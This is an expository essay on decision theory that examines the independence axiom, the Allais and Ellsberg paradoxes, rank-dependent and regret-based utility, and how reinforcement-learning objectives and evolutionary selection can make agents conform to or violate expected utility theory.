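So both sides allow the past to count when it is reasonable to care about it, but they disagree about which parts qualify. How to judge Allais's choices depends on the same question. Thornley thinks getting nothing may be worse when one had a 99% chance of winning, because of the disappointment. If so, "nothing, with extra disappointment" is a separate outcome, and someone can choose A and D without violating independence. The essay objects that with enough redescription, nobody could ever violate the axiom.

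Gustafsson gives the axiom some content again with a rule that we should treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. He admits that this takes him beyond purely formal decision theory. Somebody has to decide what it is rational to care about, because a record of choices can't settle it.

One commenter proposed removing disappointment from Allais's problems by giving the prizes to a charity and never letting the person choosing find out what it received. Nobody in the discussion knew of such an experiment, although one reader said they would still choose A and D.

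Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, also questions the argument. He points out that plans cover only the contingencies the decision-maker has in mind. Someone who never expected to learn the colour of the ball before choosing had no plan for a red ball, so they can't have broken one. Hill argues that an agent can be dynamically consistent in this sense, consider only what lies ahead, and still depart from expected utility theory. This objection seems less effective against Gustafsson's pumps, in which the trader announces every offer beforehand.

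Resolute choice can also require much more computation. A sophisticated agent can use dynamic programming, which solves a large decision tree from the end backwards, one choice at a time, because the best choice at each point depends only on what can still happen. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) points out that this method no longer works for agents that give up consequentialism, since they have to evaluate plans as a whole. If chance leads to one of 20 separate choices between two options, a sophisticated agent makes 20 comparisons, while a resolute agent that checked every plan would have to consider more than a million.

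## Decision rules that give up independence

Someone who makes Allais's choices might be following a definite rule, and Allais proposed one himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his rule starts with a gamble's expected utility and adjusts it for how widely and how lopsidedly the possible utilities spread around it.

Rules of this kind can easily recommend dominated options. Suppose an agent values a gamble by subtracting the standard deviation from the expected utility. A free ticket with a 10% chance of a prize worth 1, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The agent values the ticket at −0.2 and turns it down, although the ticket can't leave it worse off. A good replacement for expected utility theory has to allow for caution without recommending choices like this.

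### Weighting outcomes by rank

In 1982 the economist John Quiggin published a rule that manages this, now usually known as rank-dependent utility. Put a lottery's outcomes in order from worst to best, with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of getting outcome i or something better. The lottery's value is

V(L) = u₁ + r(P₂)·(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)·(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ)·(uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

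where r is a function that rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. The agent is sure of at least the worst outcome, so it starts there. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%.

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility uses the same formula as Quiggin's theory, but for a different purpose. Quiggin was describing how people choose, whereas Buchak's theory is about which choices are rational (Easwaran 2026, *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*).

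Squaring is enough to produce Allais's original choices. The table uses utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for a million and 2 for 5 million.

| Option | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1 million for sure | 1 | 1 |
| B: 10% chance of 5 million, 89% chance of 1 million | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 | 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of 1 million | 0.11² × 1 | 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of 5 million | 0.10² × 2 | 0.02 |

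The agent chooses A and D. In both problems, the riskier option replaces 1 million with 5 million on ten of the 100 tickets, which adds 0.10² = 0.01 to the option's value. It also replaces 1 million with nothing on one ticket. In the first problem, this cuts the chance of getting at least 1 million from 100% to 99% and lowers the value by 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. In the second, it cuts the chance from 11% to 10% and lowers the value by 0.11² − 0.10² = 0.0021.

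But squaring doesn't work for the common-ratio pair. Here are the values of the four lotteries if utility equals money, first with squaring and then with a milder function, the average of p and p².

| Lottery | r(p) = p² | r(p) = (p + p²)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 3000 | 3000 | 3000 |
| 80% chance of 4000 | 2560 | 2880 |
| 25% chance of 3000 | 187.5 | 468.75 |
| 20% chance of 4000 | 160 | 480 |

Dividing the winning probabilities by four divides their squares by sixteen, so the agent's choice stays the same whatever its utilities, whereas the milder function does produce the reversal. An agent that squares probabilities would therefore pass every common-ratio test of this form but fail Allais's original test, which is a good reason to use both kinds of pair.

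For gambles with two prizes, the milder function gives the same values as the disappointment-aversion model with λ = 1.5, so choices between such gambles can't show whether the agent dislikes disappointment or gives less weight to less likely improvements.

Both theories keep transitivity because they assign each lottery a single number. They also respect dominance as long as r is strictly increasing, because any improvement then raises the lottery's value. Applying r to each outcome's own probability can violate dominance. For example, if r squares probabilities, a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of 11 is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 11 = 5.25, which is less than a sure 10, even though the gamble never pays less than 10.

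Some training objectives count only the worst few percent of outcomes. For these objectives, r is flat over part of its range, so an agent trained on them may ignore improvements to its better outcomes.

The sure-thing principle also holds in the limited case where all the acts rank the possible states in the same order, because changing a shared outcome then doesn't change any state's rank.

### Is it reasonable to care about rank?

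Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that expected utility theory fails to distinguish two reasons for caution. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values the second $50 as much as the first, but would rather have $50 for certain than risk getting nothing. Both choose a certain $50 over a coin flip for $100, and expected utility theory can explain both choices only with a utility function that flattens out. Buchak's theory explains Alice's choice that way, but explains Bob's with a curved risk function, r.

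Someone choosing how to pursue their goals has to judge how much they want each result and how likely each action is to produce it. Buchak thinks they must also decide how much a secure minimum matters compared with a chance of something excellent. Expected utility theory allows only one answer to that last question, and Buchak sees no reason everyone should give it.

This also avoids Rabin's problem, in which caution over small sums leads to absurd caution over large ones. If Bob values money evenly and squares his chances, he refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 however rich he is. He still accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning anything above $3,000. (That is a lot of caution, so squaring is better as an illustration than as a portrait of anyone.)

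The main objection to Buchak's theory concerns choices over time. In Hammond's urn problem, the agent with the milder function gets to choose between a sure 3000 and an 80% chance of 4000 only if the ball is red. Committing to the gamble before the draw is worth 480. If the agent sees the ball first, it will choose the sure 3000, so the prospect is worth only 468.75 before the draw. The agent would therefore pay up to 11.25 to commit before seeing the ball. Buchak has appealed to resolute choice in reply, so the argument again depends on whether an agent can reasonably stick to a plan.

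Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, also answers critics who doubt that the theory can explain Allais's choices, because even a guaranteed million leaves the rest of life uncertain. Suppose luck elsewhere will raise or lower the agent's final utility by 0.2, with equal probability, whatever it chooses. If the agent squares probabilities, A is now worth 0.900 and B about 0.910, while D is still better than C. The agent therefore takes B and D, as an expected utility maximiser might.

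If a defender says that people leave the rest of their lives out of the calculation when they compare prizes, then the theory's advice depends on how much they leave out. Expected utility theory doesn't have this problem, because luck of this kind adds the same amount to the value of every option.

Quiggin's theory has a different weakness as a description of behaviour, because it gives up independence but keeps transitivity and dominance. In the study by Dembo and colleagues, students wasted far more of their money by contradicting themselves and choosing dominated options than by violating independence.

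### When the probabilities are unknown

Daniel Ellsberg described another challenge to Savage's theory in 1961. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. People choose between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow". Each winning bet pays $100.

| Winning colours | Chance of winning | Worst case |
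|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Most people prefer red in the first choice and "black or yellow" in the second. No probabilities fit both preferences, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the opposite. The two choices differ only in what both bets pay on yellow, so these preferences violate the sure-thing principle. They show ambiguity aversion, a dislike of betting when the odds are unknown.

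The maxmin rule explains this by giving the agent a set of possible probability functions instead of one. The agent works out each option's expected utility under every function in the set and picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. The last column of the table gives these minimums if winning has a utility of 1, and the options the rule picks match the usual choices.

Because considering only the worst case may seem too pessimistic, another rule takes a weighted average of the worst case and the agent's best estimate. If the best estimate is that black and yellow are equally likely, and the agent gives that estimate half the weight, the bet on black is worth 1/6 and the bet on "red or yellow" is worth 1/2. With these values, the agent still makes the usual choices.

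When the probabilities are known, the set of probability functions has only one member, and maxmin is the same as expected utility theory. A maxmin agent therefore passes Allais's test, which uses known probabilities, but fails Ellsberg's, which includes unknown ones. An agent that uses risk-weighted expected utility with a single probability function can fail Allais's test and pass Ellsberg's. Lotteries with stated probabilities don't test how an agent handles unknown ones.

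Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking* that a trader can exploit any agent with preferences like Ellsberg's, whatever rule it follows. Their proof covers agents with complete and transitive preferences.

Suppose an agent can make $100 bets on a fair coin toss or on the color of a ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. It would rather bet on heads than on red, and on tails than on black. Before it knows whether it has won, it may learn whether the results "match" (heads with red, or tails with black).

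If they match, the bets on heads and red will win or lose together, so the agent must rank them equally. If they don't match, suppose the agent ranks red at least as high as heads. Then it prefers heads now but knows that it won't after the news, whatever the news is.

A trader can use this. The agent holds the bet on heads and owes $1 on it, win or lose. For another $1, the trader will leave it alone. Otherwise he will tell the agent whether the results match and then offer a bet on red, with no debt attached. The agent knows that it would accept this offer in either case, so refusing to pay means ending up with the bet on red. If it prefers heads by enough, it pays the second dollar, although it could have kept its original bet for free by turning down both offers. (For a weaker preference, the trader uses smaller sums.)

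If the agent would prefer heads to red after learning that the results don't match, it would also prefer black to tails, because black then wins exactly when heads does and tails wins exactly when red does. The trader can therefore run the same scheme with black and tails.

Paying to avoid the news seems less strange for a maxmin agent because the news makes a clear bet ambiguous. At first the coin has a known 50% chance of landing heads. Once the agent learns that the results match, the chance of heads equals the proportion of red balls in the urn, which could be anything.

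The proof isn't circular, because it doesn't assume the sure-thing principle. It does assume that the agent ignores possibilities its evidence has ruled out and predicts its own later choices. A resolute agent could refuse both offers. Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that the inference from exploitability to irrationality needs further defence, including a proof that suitable agents without ambiguity sensitivity can't be exploited. Their argument makes it much harder to find a rule that keeps Ellsberg's preferences and avoids exploitation through a technicality, but it won't persuade someone who already accepts resolute choice.

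### Options that can't be compared

All these rules rank every option. The philosopher Isaac Levi dropped the requirement that every option be ranked but kept independence. As Helzner explains, Levi allowed an agent's utilities as well as its probabilities to be indeterminate, so one option need not be better than, worse than, or as good as another.

Levi's rule first permits any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one pairing of the agent's probability and utility functions. An agent facing the common-ratio pair might have two utility functions. Both assign 0 to winning nothing and 1 to winning 3000, but one assigns 1.2 to winning 4000 and the other assigns 4/3.

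| Utility of 4000 | Sure 3000 | 80% chance of 4000 | 25% chance of 3000 | 20% chance of 4000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 4/3 | 1 | 1.07 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Each function satisfies independence and ranks the same prize higher in both problems, but the higher-ranked prize differs between the two functions. Both options are therefore permissible in both problems.

Levi's full procedure narrows down the permissible options in further steps, the last of which selects the option with the best worst outcome. This favours the sure 3000 in the first problem. In the second, both options could pay nothing, so the agent may take either. It can therefore choose the sure 3000 and then the 20% chance of 4000 without preferring that chance to the 25% chance of 3000.

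Like cautious expected utility, this account allows violations of independence in only one direction. If an agent turns down the sure 3000, the gamble must be better under all its utility functions, so the agent can't then choose the 25% chance of 3000. Most of the violations in Jain and Nielsen's experiment went in the direction this account rules out. The account also leaves the second choice open, so it permits Allais's pattern but doesn't predict it.

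Levi's reading still matters for interpreting a test because, as Helzner points out, choices between pairs of options don't by themselves show which assumption of the theory has failed. Defenders of expected utility theory can also argue against Levi's agent, but they need the money-pump argument for completeness, which is more controversial.

### Describing outcomes more finely

Another way to keep independence is to describe the outcomes in more detail, as Thornley did with disappointment, so that "nothing, having turned down a sure million" counts as a different outcome from plain "nothing".

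Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) develop a detailed theory of this kind in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. An outcome in their theory includes what the agent chose, what it received and what it would have received from the other options. They mainly have in mind decisions like medical treatment, where a doctor may think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, but the theory also covers regret about money.

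They use a formula that the economist David Bell proposed in 1982. If the agent receives y and the other option would have paid z, the utility is

y + 1 − e^(−λ(y − z)).

Getting more than the alternative would have given adds at most 1, while getting less can subtract a great deal. With λ = 0.003, getting 1000 less subtracts about 19, getting 3000 less subtracts about 8,100, and getting 4000 less subtracts about 162,750.

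Koch and colleagues assume that the two lotteries have separate draws. The table gives the resulting expected utilities. It also includes a version in which the two risky options share one draw, so the 4000 ticket wins only when the 3000 ticket does.

| Problem | 3000 option | 4000 option |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 3000 or an 80% chance of 4000 | 2,985 | 1,580 |
| 25% chance of 3000 or 20% chance of 4000, separate draws | −23,664 | −820 |
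| 25% chance of 3000 or 20% chance of 4000, shared draw | 746 | 395 |

With separate draws, the agent takes the sure 3000 in the first problem and the 20% chance of 4000 in the second. In the second problem, an agent who picks the 3000 option has a 15% chance of getting nothing when the other ticket would have paid 4000, and the regret from that outcome outweighs everything else. In the first problem, an agent who picks the sure 3000 can miss out on only 1000.

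This agent satisfies independence over the finer outcomes. If outcomes are only amounts of money, both risky options add the same 75% chance of nothing, so independence applies. But when outcomes include the choice and its alternative, getting nothing after choosing the 4000 ticket is a different outcome from getting nothing after choosing the 3000 ticket, so the two options no longer have a shared part for the agent to ignore.

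The numbers needed are rather extreme. With λ = 0.002, the agent takes the 4000 option both times, so there is no switch to explain. With λ = 0.003 and separate draws, both risky options are worth less than 0, the utility of getting nothing and missing nothing, so the agent would prefer not to be offered them at all.

Regret can also produce circular choices over money. In an example from Koch and colleagues, three lotteries have equal chances of paying these sums:

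- Lottery a: 2, 4 or 9
- Lottery b: 1, 6 or 8
- Lottery c: 3, 5 or 7

An agent that cares only about doing better than the option it turned down picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, because each beats the next with probability 5/9. Under the theory, this isn't a cycle, because "a when b was the alternative" and "a when c was the alternative" are different things. But if the agent treats each offer as a new choice between two lotteries, a trader could charge it to swap a for c, c for b, and b for a.

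### Limits on redescription

*On The Independence Axiom* objects to defending the axiom by redescribing outcomes. If outcomes include the agent's feelings and the history of the decision, no choice can violate the axiom, so it rules nothing out. The axiom does constrain choices when outcomes are sums of money or lives saved, but then Allais's choices violate it.

This objection is too strong if the details are fixed in advance. Once Koch and colleagues have chosen Bell's formula and a value for λ, the theory makes predictions that could turn out false. In the last row of their problem's table, for example, both risky tickets depend on the same draw, so the agent should go back to the 3000 option and the reversal should disappear. A switch to the 4000 ticket even then would need another explanation. The objection does apply to anyone who looks at the choices first and then invents an outcome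 to fit them.

The philosophers John Broome, Philip Pettit and James Dreier have written about when outcomes that look the same should count as different. Gustafsson settles this question by asking whether it is rational to care about the difference.

Koch and colleagues state the usual restriction as an extra axiom, which requires the agent to be indifferent to what the options it didn't choose would have yielded. Adding it to the other four axioms recovers ordinary utilities. This makes the disagreement easier to locate, but it doesn't show whether a reasonable agent must accept the extra axiom.

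Finer outcomes create another problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Broome. The theory requires the agent to have preferences over all lotteries, including impossible ones. If "nothing, having turned down a sure million" is an outcome, the agent must rank lotteries that include it even when nobody offered a sure million. Koch and colleagues accept a similar requirement. Their agent must rank even policies that require knowing in advance what every option will yield, although no real decision-maker could follow one.

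### Maximising long-run growth

The essay's preferred alternative to expected utility theory is to maximise the long-run growth rate of wealth. Suppose an agent plays a game in which each round multiplies its stake by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The stake grows by 5% per round on average. But an agent that always stakes everything loses about 5% per round in the long run, because it will usually see about as many good rounds as bad ones, and one of each leaves it with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of its wealth. Staking a quarter of its wealth each round gives the highest long-run growth rate, about 0.6% per round.

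Over many independent rounds, the growth rate approaches the average logarithm of the factor by which each round multiplies the agent's wealth. Maximising growth in such a game therefore means maximising expected utility with u(x) = log x. An agent that does this satisfies independence, however carefully it plans ahead.

Commenters made this point, and *On The Independence Axiom* replies that the two agents differ when gains and losses add to wealth instead of multiplying it. In that case, the growth maximiser considers only average winnings, while an agent with logarithmic utility remains cautious. With a wealth of 1,000, the agent with logarithmic utility refuses an even chance of winning 600 or losing 500, and the growth maximiser accepts. Both accept an even chance of winning 6 or losing 5. They differ only when the stakes are large, and the growth maximiser's willingness to risk ruin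 at those stakes is hard to defend as a way of achieving growth.

According to the author, the change in attitude violates independence because the part two lotteries share can determine whether the whole process is additive or multiplicative, and so change how the agent ranks the parts that differ. But the axiom applies to a single ranking of lotteries over outcomes. If outcomes are sums of money, this agent may have no such ranking, because it may evaluate the same lottery differently depending on the process behind it. If the process is part of the outcome, the shared part has to include it, and the example needs a rule for mixing the two kinds of process. One commenter argued that growth maximisation can't compare some lotteries of different kinds, which would make the problem a failure of completeness. For repeated multiplicative bets, at least, the growth maximiser isn't a counterexample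 to expected utility theory.

The essay's attempt to explain Ellsberg's choices by growth also fails. It argues that uncertainty about the urn lowers the average growth rate, because growth is a concave function of the probability p of winning, meaning that its graph bends downwards. But for an agent that stakes a fraction f of its wealth at even odds, the essay gives the growth rate as

p·log(1 + f) + (1 − p)·log(1 − f),

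and the graph of this against p is a straight line. Averaging over the possible urns gives the same growth rate as using the average probability. An unknown urn could even be better for a patient growth maximiser. If it can bet on either colour at even odds, it can't profit from an urn that it knows to be half red and half black, but with repeated draws from an unknown urn it could learn which colour is more common and bet on that.

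## How training produces or breaks conformity

A reinforcement learner can satisfy expected utility theory without being designed to, because it is usually trained to maximise expected total reward, which is a probability-weighted average. If the reward is 1 for winning 3000 and 1.2 for winning 4000, the best strategy is to take the 3000 option in both problems of the common-ratio pair. If the reward is the money itself, the best strategy is to take the 4000 option in both. A perfect learner satisfies independence in either case, with total reward as its utility, whether or not the reward measures what the designer wanted.

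Real learners can depart from expected utility theory because they have seen too few outcomes, because something in training distorted those outcomes, or because the designer chose a different objective.

### Which goals a reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out which conditions a goal must meet for this to be true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022). They describe a goal as a set of preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, or complete records of what the agent observed and did. If the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function over histories represents them. A designer could then reward each step by the amount it adds to the utility of the history so far.

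That reward might depend on everything that had happened before, whereas most reinforcement learning uses rewards that depend only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward of this simpler kind can express the goal exactly when the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It says that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed number γ(t), from 0 to 1. The utility function then has the form

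u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for step t and h is the rest of the history.

Suppose a robot should water a plant on exactly one of two days. Watering on the second day is good if the robot did nothing on the first day, and bad if it has already watered. The first step can therefore reverse the preference between two later histories, which no γ(t) from 0 to 1 allows. The robot's preferences can still satisfy all four of the original axioms, with a utility of 1 for watering once and 0 for anything else. To express this goal, the designer can let the robot observe whether it has already watered the plant. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes related methods that track a running total, for goals such as keeping the total within a range.

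A reward also can't leave two outcomes incomparable, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. A designer with no settled view on how to weigh speed against safety still has to pick numbers, and the learner will then trade one for the other at the rate those numbers set.

### Objectives that violate independence

Designers often want something other than the highest average. A company might want to maximize profit while keeping its average safety score at or above zero. Suppose it compares options A and B, and then compares an equal mixture of A and C with an equal mixture of B and C, where C makes no profit but has a safety score of 1.

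| Option | Average profit | Average safety score | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 10 | −1 | No |
| Half A, half C | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half B, half C | 5 | 0 | Yes |

The company prefers A to B, but prefers the mixture containing B to the mixture containing A, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues note that constraints like this one can also violate continuity.

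Another common approach is to subtract a penalty for variance from the expected reward. In one example, an agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and can then choose a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of its first reward, its total is always 1, with no variance. When the penalty is more than twice the variance, the second strategy scores higher, so an agent that first received 1 turns down another 1. Better training won't remove this behaviour, because it maximises the objective.

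Some designers train an agent to maximize the average of its worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The table shows how an agent trained this way on the worst 90% of its outcomes would value the common-ratio pair.

| Lottery | Average of all outcomes | Average of the worst 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Sure 3000 | 3000 | 3000 |
| 80% chance of 4000 | 3200 | 3111 |
| 25% chance of 3000 | 750 | 500 |
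| 20% chance of 4000 | 800 | 444 |

This agent chooses the 80% chance of 4000 over the sure 3000, but the 25% chance of 3000 over the 20% chance of 4000. Most people in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment reversed in the opposite direction. The agent's objective leaves out the best 10% of outcomes, which takes ten percentage points off the chance of winning in every gamble. Before rescaling, this cuts the value of an 80% chance by an eighth and that of a 20% chance by half.

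The reversal appears whenever the agent is trained on its worst 80% to 95% of outcomes. Above 95%, the agent takes the 4000 option in both problems. On Allais's original problems, the agent trained on its worst 90% chooses A and C (the sure million and then the 11% chance of a million), however large the top prize is. It therefore passes that test but fails the common-ratio one.

An objective like this can also make an agent resolute. If training on Hammond's urn problem scores whole episodes from before the draw, the agent learns to take the 3000 after a red ball, because that plan scores 500 and the plan to gamble scores 444. It would take the gamble if it faced the same choice without a draw. Training has taught it only the plan, so it has no temptation to overcome.

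*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of objective to language models and makes the share of worst outcomes an adjustable setting. In a test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method scored between 8.7 and 9.4 at four settings not used in training, compared with 1.1 to 1.8 for prompting alone. The outcomes in this training are scores for the model's own answers, so the model might not treat gambles over money the same way.

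Training can even aim for human-like violations. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning*, Prashanth, Jie and colleagues (2015) designed algorithms that maximise value as prospect theory defines it, with distorted probabilities. The learner has to estimate the whole distribution of its rewards, not just their average, and its best strategy may involve choosing at random. An expected utility maximiser never needs to randomise, because a random mixture of options can't be better than the best of them.

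### Learning from a few tries

An agent with an ordinary objective can also look incoherent because it has too little experience. Suppose it doesn't know the probabilities, tries each option once, and picks the one that gave the larger reward, tossing a coin if the rewards were equal.

When one option is a sure 3000, this agent picks the gamble whenever its single try of the gamble paid 4000, which happens 80% of the time. When both options are risky, there are three possibilities.

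| Result of the two tries | Probability | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| The 4000 option pays | 20% | 4000 option |
| Only the 3000 option pays | 20% | 3000 option |
| Neither pays | 60% | Coin toss |

It therefore picks the riskier 4000 option 50% of the time, down from 80% in the first problem. Among Kahneman and Tversky's subjects, the share choosing that option rose between the two problems.

This agent's only goal is to maximize its average winnings, and with enough tries it would choose the 4000 option in both problems, but learning can be slow. If it tries each option 100 times and compares the averages, it picks the 4000 option about 89% of the time in the first problem and only about 60% in the second, where the averages are close together.

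*A model of discrete choice based on reinforcement learning under short-term memory* (Perepelitsa, 2019) describes a learner that knows each lottery's average payoff but also reacts to the latest payoff it received. Each option's strength is its average payoff, plus the latest payoff if the learner has just chosen that option. The chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(strength/β), so a smaller β makes the learner more likely to pick the stronger option.

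With 4000 counted as one unit and β set at 0.1, the value used in Perepelitsa's graph of the Allais pattern, the learner picks the sure 3000 about 99% of the time over a long series of choices. When both options are risky, it picks the 20% chance of 4000 about 51.5% of the time. Perepelitsa treats the option picked more often as the preferred one, and by that definition the learner shows the usual human reversal.

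A sure outcome has an advantage here because the learner never has a reason to leave it. After receiving 3000, the learner switches to the gamble less than once in a thousand times. After the gamble pays nothing, it switches to the sure option 38% of the time and then stays there. In the risky problem, both options usually pay nothing, so the learner doesn't stay with either for long, and it chooses the 4000 option slightly more often because that option pays more on average.

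With a long memory, the recent payoffs settle to their averages, and this learner would pick the 4000 option more often in both problems (73% and 56%). *RPS(1) preferences* (Perepelitsa, 2019), which presents an earlier version of the model, argues that preferences approach expected utility as memory grows. The later paper adds the condition that the fixed starting strengths must be equal or proportional to the expected utilities. Otherwise, a bias towards one option can remain however much the learner experiences.

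Perepelitsa also proves that the short-memory learner can have circular preferences, although it never prefers a dominated lottery.

The one-try agent and Perepelitsa's learner both have little experience, but their choices shift in opposite directions, so limited experience alone doesn't predict a certainty effect. What the learner already knows and how strongly it reacts to each result also matter.

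### Learning more from bad surprises

Many reinforcement learners adjust their estimates using a temporal-difference error, the gap between what they predicted and what they found. For a one-step gamble, the learner has an estimate V, receives a payoff x, and moves V by a small fraction of x − V. Over time, V settles around the average payoff.

*Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) changes this by applying a utility function to the error. The simplest case is to multiply every negative error by a number k greater than 1, so that bad surprises move the estimate more than good ones. For a gamble that pays 4000 with probability p, and otherwise nothing, V then settles where the upward and downward adjustments balance:

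p(4000 − V) = k(1 − p)V, so V = 4000p / [p + k(1 − p)].

With k = 1.5, the common-ratio pair comes out as follows.

| Lottery | Settled estimate |
|---|---|
| Sure 3000 | 3000 |
| 80% chance of 4000 | 2909 |
| 25% chance of 3000 | 545 |
| 20% chance of 4000 | 571 |

The learner takes the sure 3000 and then the 20% chance of 4000. Any k above 4/3 produces this reversal. A sure payoff causes no surprises once the learner knows about it, so it keeps its full value. The learner treats the 80% chance as if it were about 73%, and the 20% chance as if it were about 14%. Gul's model of disappointment aversion gives the same values if utility equals money.

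If the designer instead applied a curved function to the payoff before the learner calculated its error, V would settle at the gamble's expected utility, and the learner would satisfy independence. Both designs can make an agent cautious, but only changing the error makes it violate independence.

With other functions, the method in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* produces different attitudes to gains and losses, and distorted probabilities like those in prospect theory. It also fitted human subjects' choices significantly better than the standard method. This is some evidence that people depart from expected utility theory partly because of how they learn.

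### Changing what happens in training

A designer can also change the agent's experience without changing its objective. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) did this with meta-learning, in which an agent with memory trains on many related tasks and learns how to learn a new one. With ordinary training, such agents learn to maximise the average payoff, given what they have seen so far. They become risk-seeking if another agent anticipates their plans during training and helps them succeed.

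Interference of the opposite kind could produce a certainty effect. Suppose that during training a hidden opponent spoils one in ten of the wins from any gamble but can't touch sure payoffs. An 80% chance of 4000 is then a 72% chance, worth 2880 on average, so the agent learns to take a sure 3000 instead. With the same interference, a 25% chance of 3000 is worth 675 and a 20% chance of 4000 is worth 720, so it learns to take the 20% chance of 4000. Both choices maximise expected reward during training. If a tester then offers the same lotteries with accurate probabilities, the agent violates independence, because it still chooses as if gambles could be spoiled and sure payoffs couldn't.

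*Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a test of five meta-trained agents that differed in one training parameter. Each agent chose repeatedly between a certain payoff and a risky one. Agents with low values of the parameter took the risky payoff only when its average was sufficiently higher than the certain payoff, while agents with high values took it even when its average was somewhat lower. The agent meant to be risk neutral was slightly risk averse. These results don't show whether the agents violated independence, because a curved utility function could explain a fixed preference for or against risk.

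### Selection by evolution

Evolution can also shape a decision strategy without anyone specifying a reward. The economist Arthur Robson argued in 1996 that natural selection need not favour expected utility maximisers if a whole population faces the same risk.

Suppose each year is equally likely to be dry or wet. Animals that nest in the valley have three offspring in a dry year and none in a wet year, and the reverse is true for those that nest on the hill. A lineage that always nests in the same place dies out in the first year with the wrong weather for that place. But if each animal chooses at random, about half the lineage breeds successfully every year, so it averages 1.5 offspring per animal and keeps growing.

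Every individual in these three lineages has the same lottery, a 50% chance of three offspring and a 50% chance of none. Expected utility theory applied to an individual's own offspring therefore ranks them equally, but selection favours some over others. Selection also favours a mixture of two equally bad strategies over either one, which violates the independence axiom. The theory fits if we take the outcome to be the growth of the whole lineage, just as it fits an agent that maximises the long-run growth of its wealth through repeated multiplicative bets. Something similar could happen to computer programs if researchers select them by performance and every copy faces the same random events.

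In 2016, the economists Jakub Steiner and Colin Stewart gave another reason why distorted probabilities might be useful. An agent with noisy perception tends to choose options that look better than they are. Suppose ten options are each worth 100, but the agent's estimate of each is 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. The best-looking option will almost certainly look worth 110. So the agent overestimates the option it picks, on average, even when its estimates across all options are right on average.

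Steiner and Stewart showed that when an agent perceives probabilities with noise, the best correction can include overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones, as in prospect theory. Making such an agent take probabilities at face value would then lower its average payoff. But the correction is useful only if there is noise, so an agent that learned it in a noisy setting could do worse where it can read the probabilities exactly.

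In the master's thesis *How has evolution shaped our decision making*, Nanotti (2020) used simulated evolution to look for human-like violations. In a typical run, a population of 100 small neural networks made 150 choices between lotteries in each of 500 generations. The more successful networks produced slightly altered copies of themselves. Some populations evolved with known probabilities and others with varying degrees of uncertainty about them. Nanotti then tested every population on 50 new choices with known probabilities.

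Rank-dependent utility fitted the networks' choices significantly better than expected utility in nine of twelve comparisons. When only the most successful networks were likely to reproduce, the fitted curves showed that the networks were risk-seeking and often gave too little weight to small probabilities. With milder selection, the networks tended to be risk averse, and several populations gave small probabilities too much weight, as people do when they read about lotteries. Nanotti notes that people who learn the odds from experience seem to neglect rare events instead.

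The test accounted for rank-dependent utility's extra parameter, but compared the theory with only one family of utility functions. A utility function with a different shape might have fitted just as well. A common-ratio or common-consequence pair would give stronger evidence.

*Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* describes a larger simulation in which evolution shaped how agents learn from rewards. The researchers tested 100,000 evolved agents on pairs of options with equal average payoffs but different amounts of risk. Agents from environments with at least one task that favoured risk-taking were more cautious about gains than about losses, as prospect theory describes. A utility function that is concave for gains and convex for losses could also produce this pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence against independence either.

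### Tuning language models

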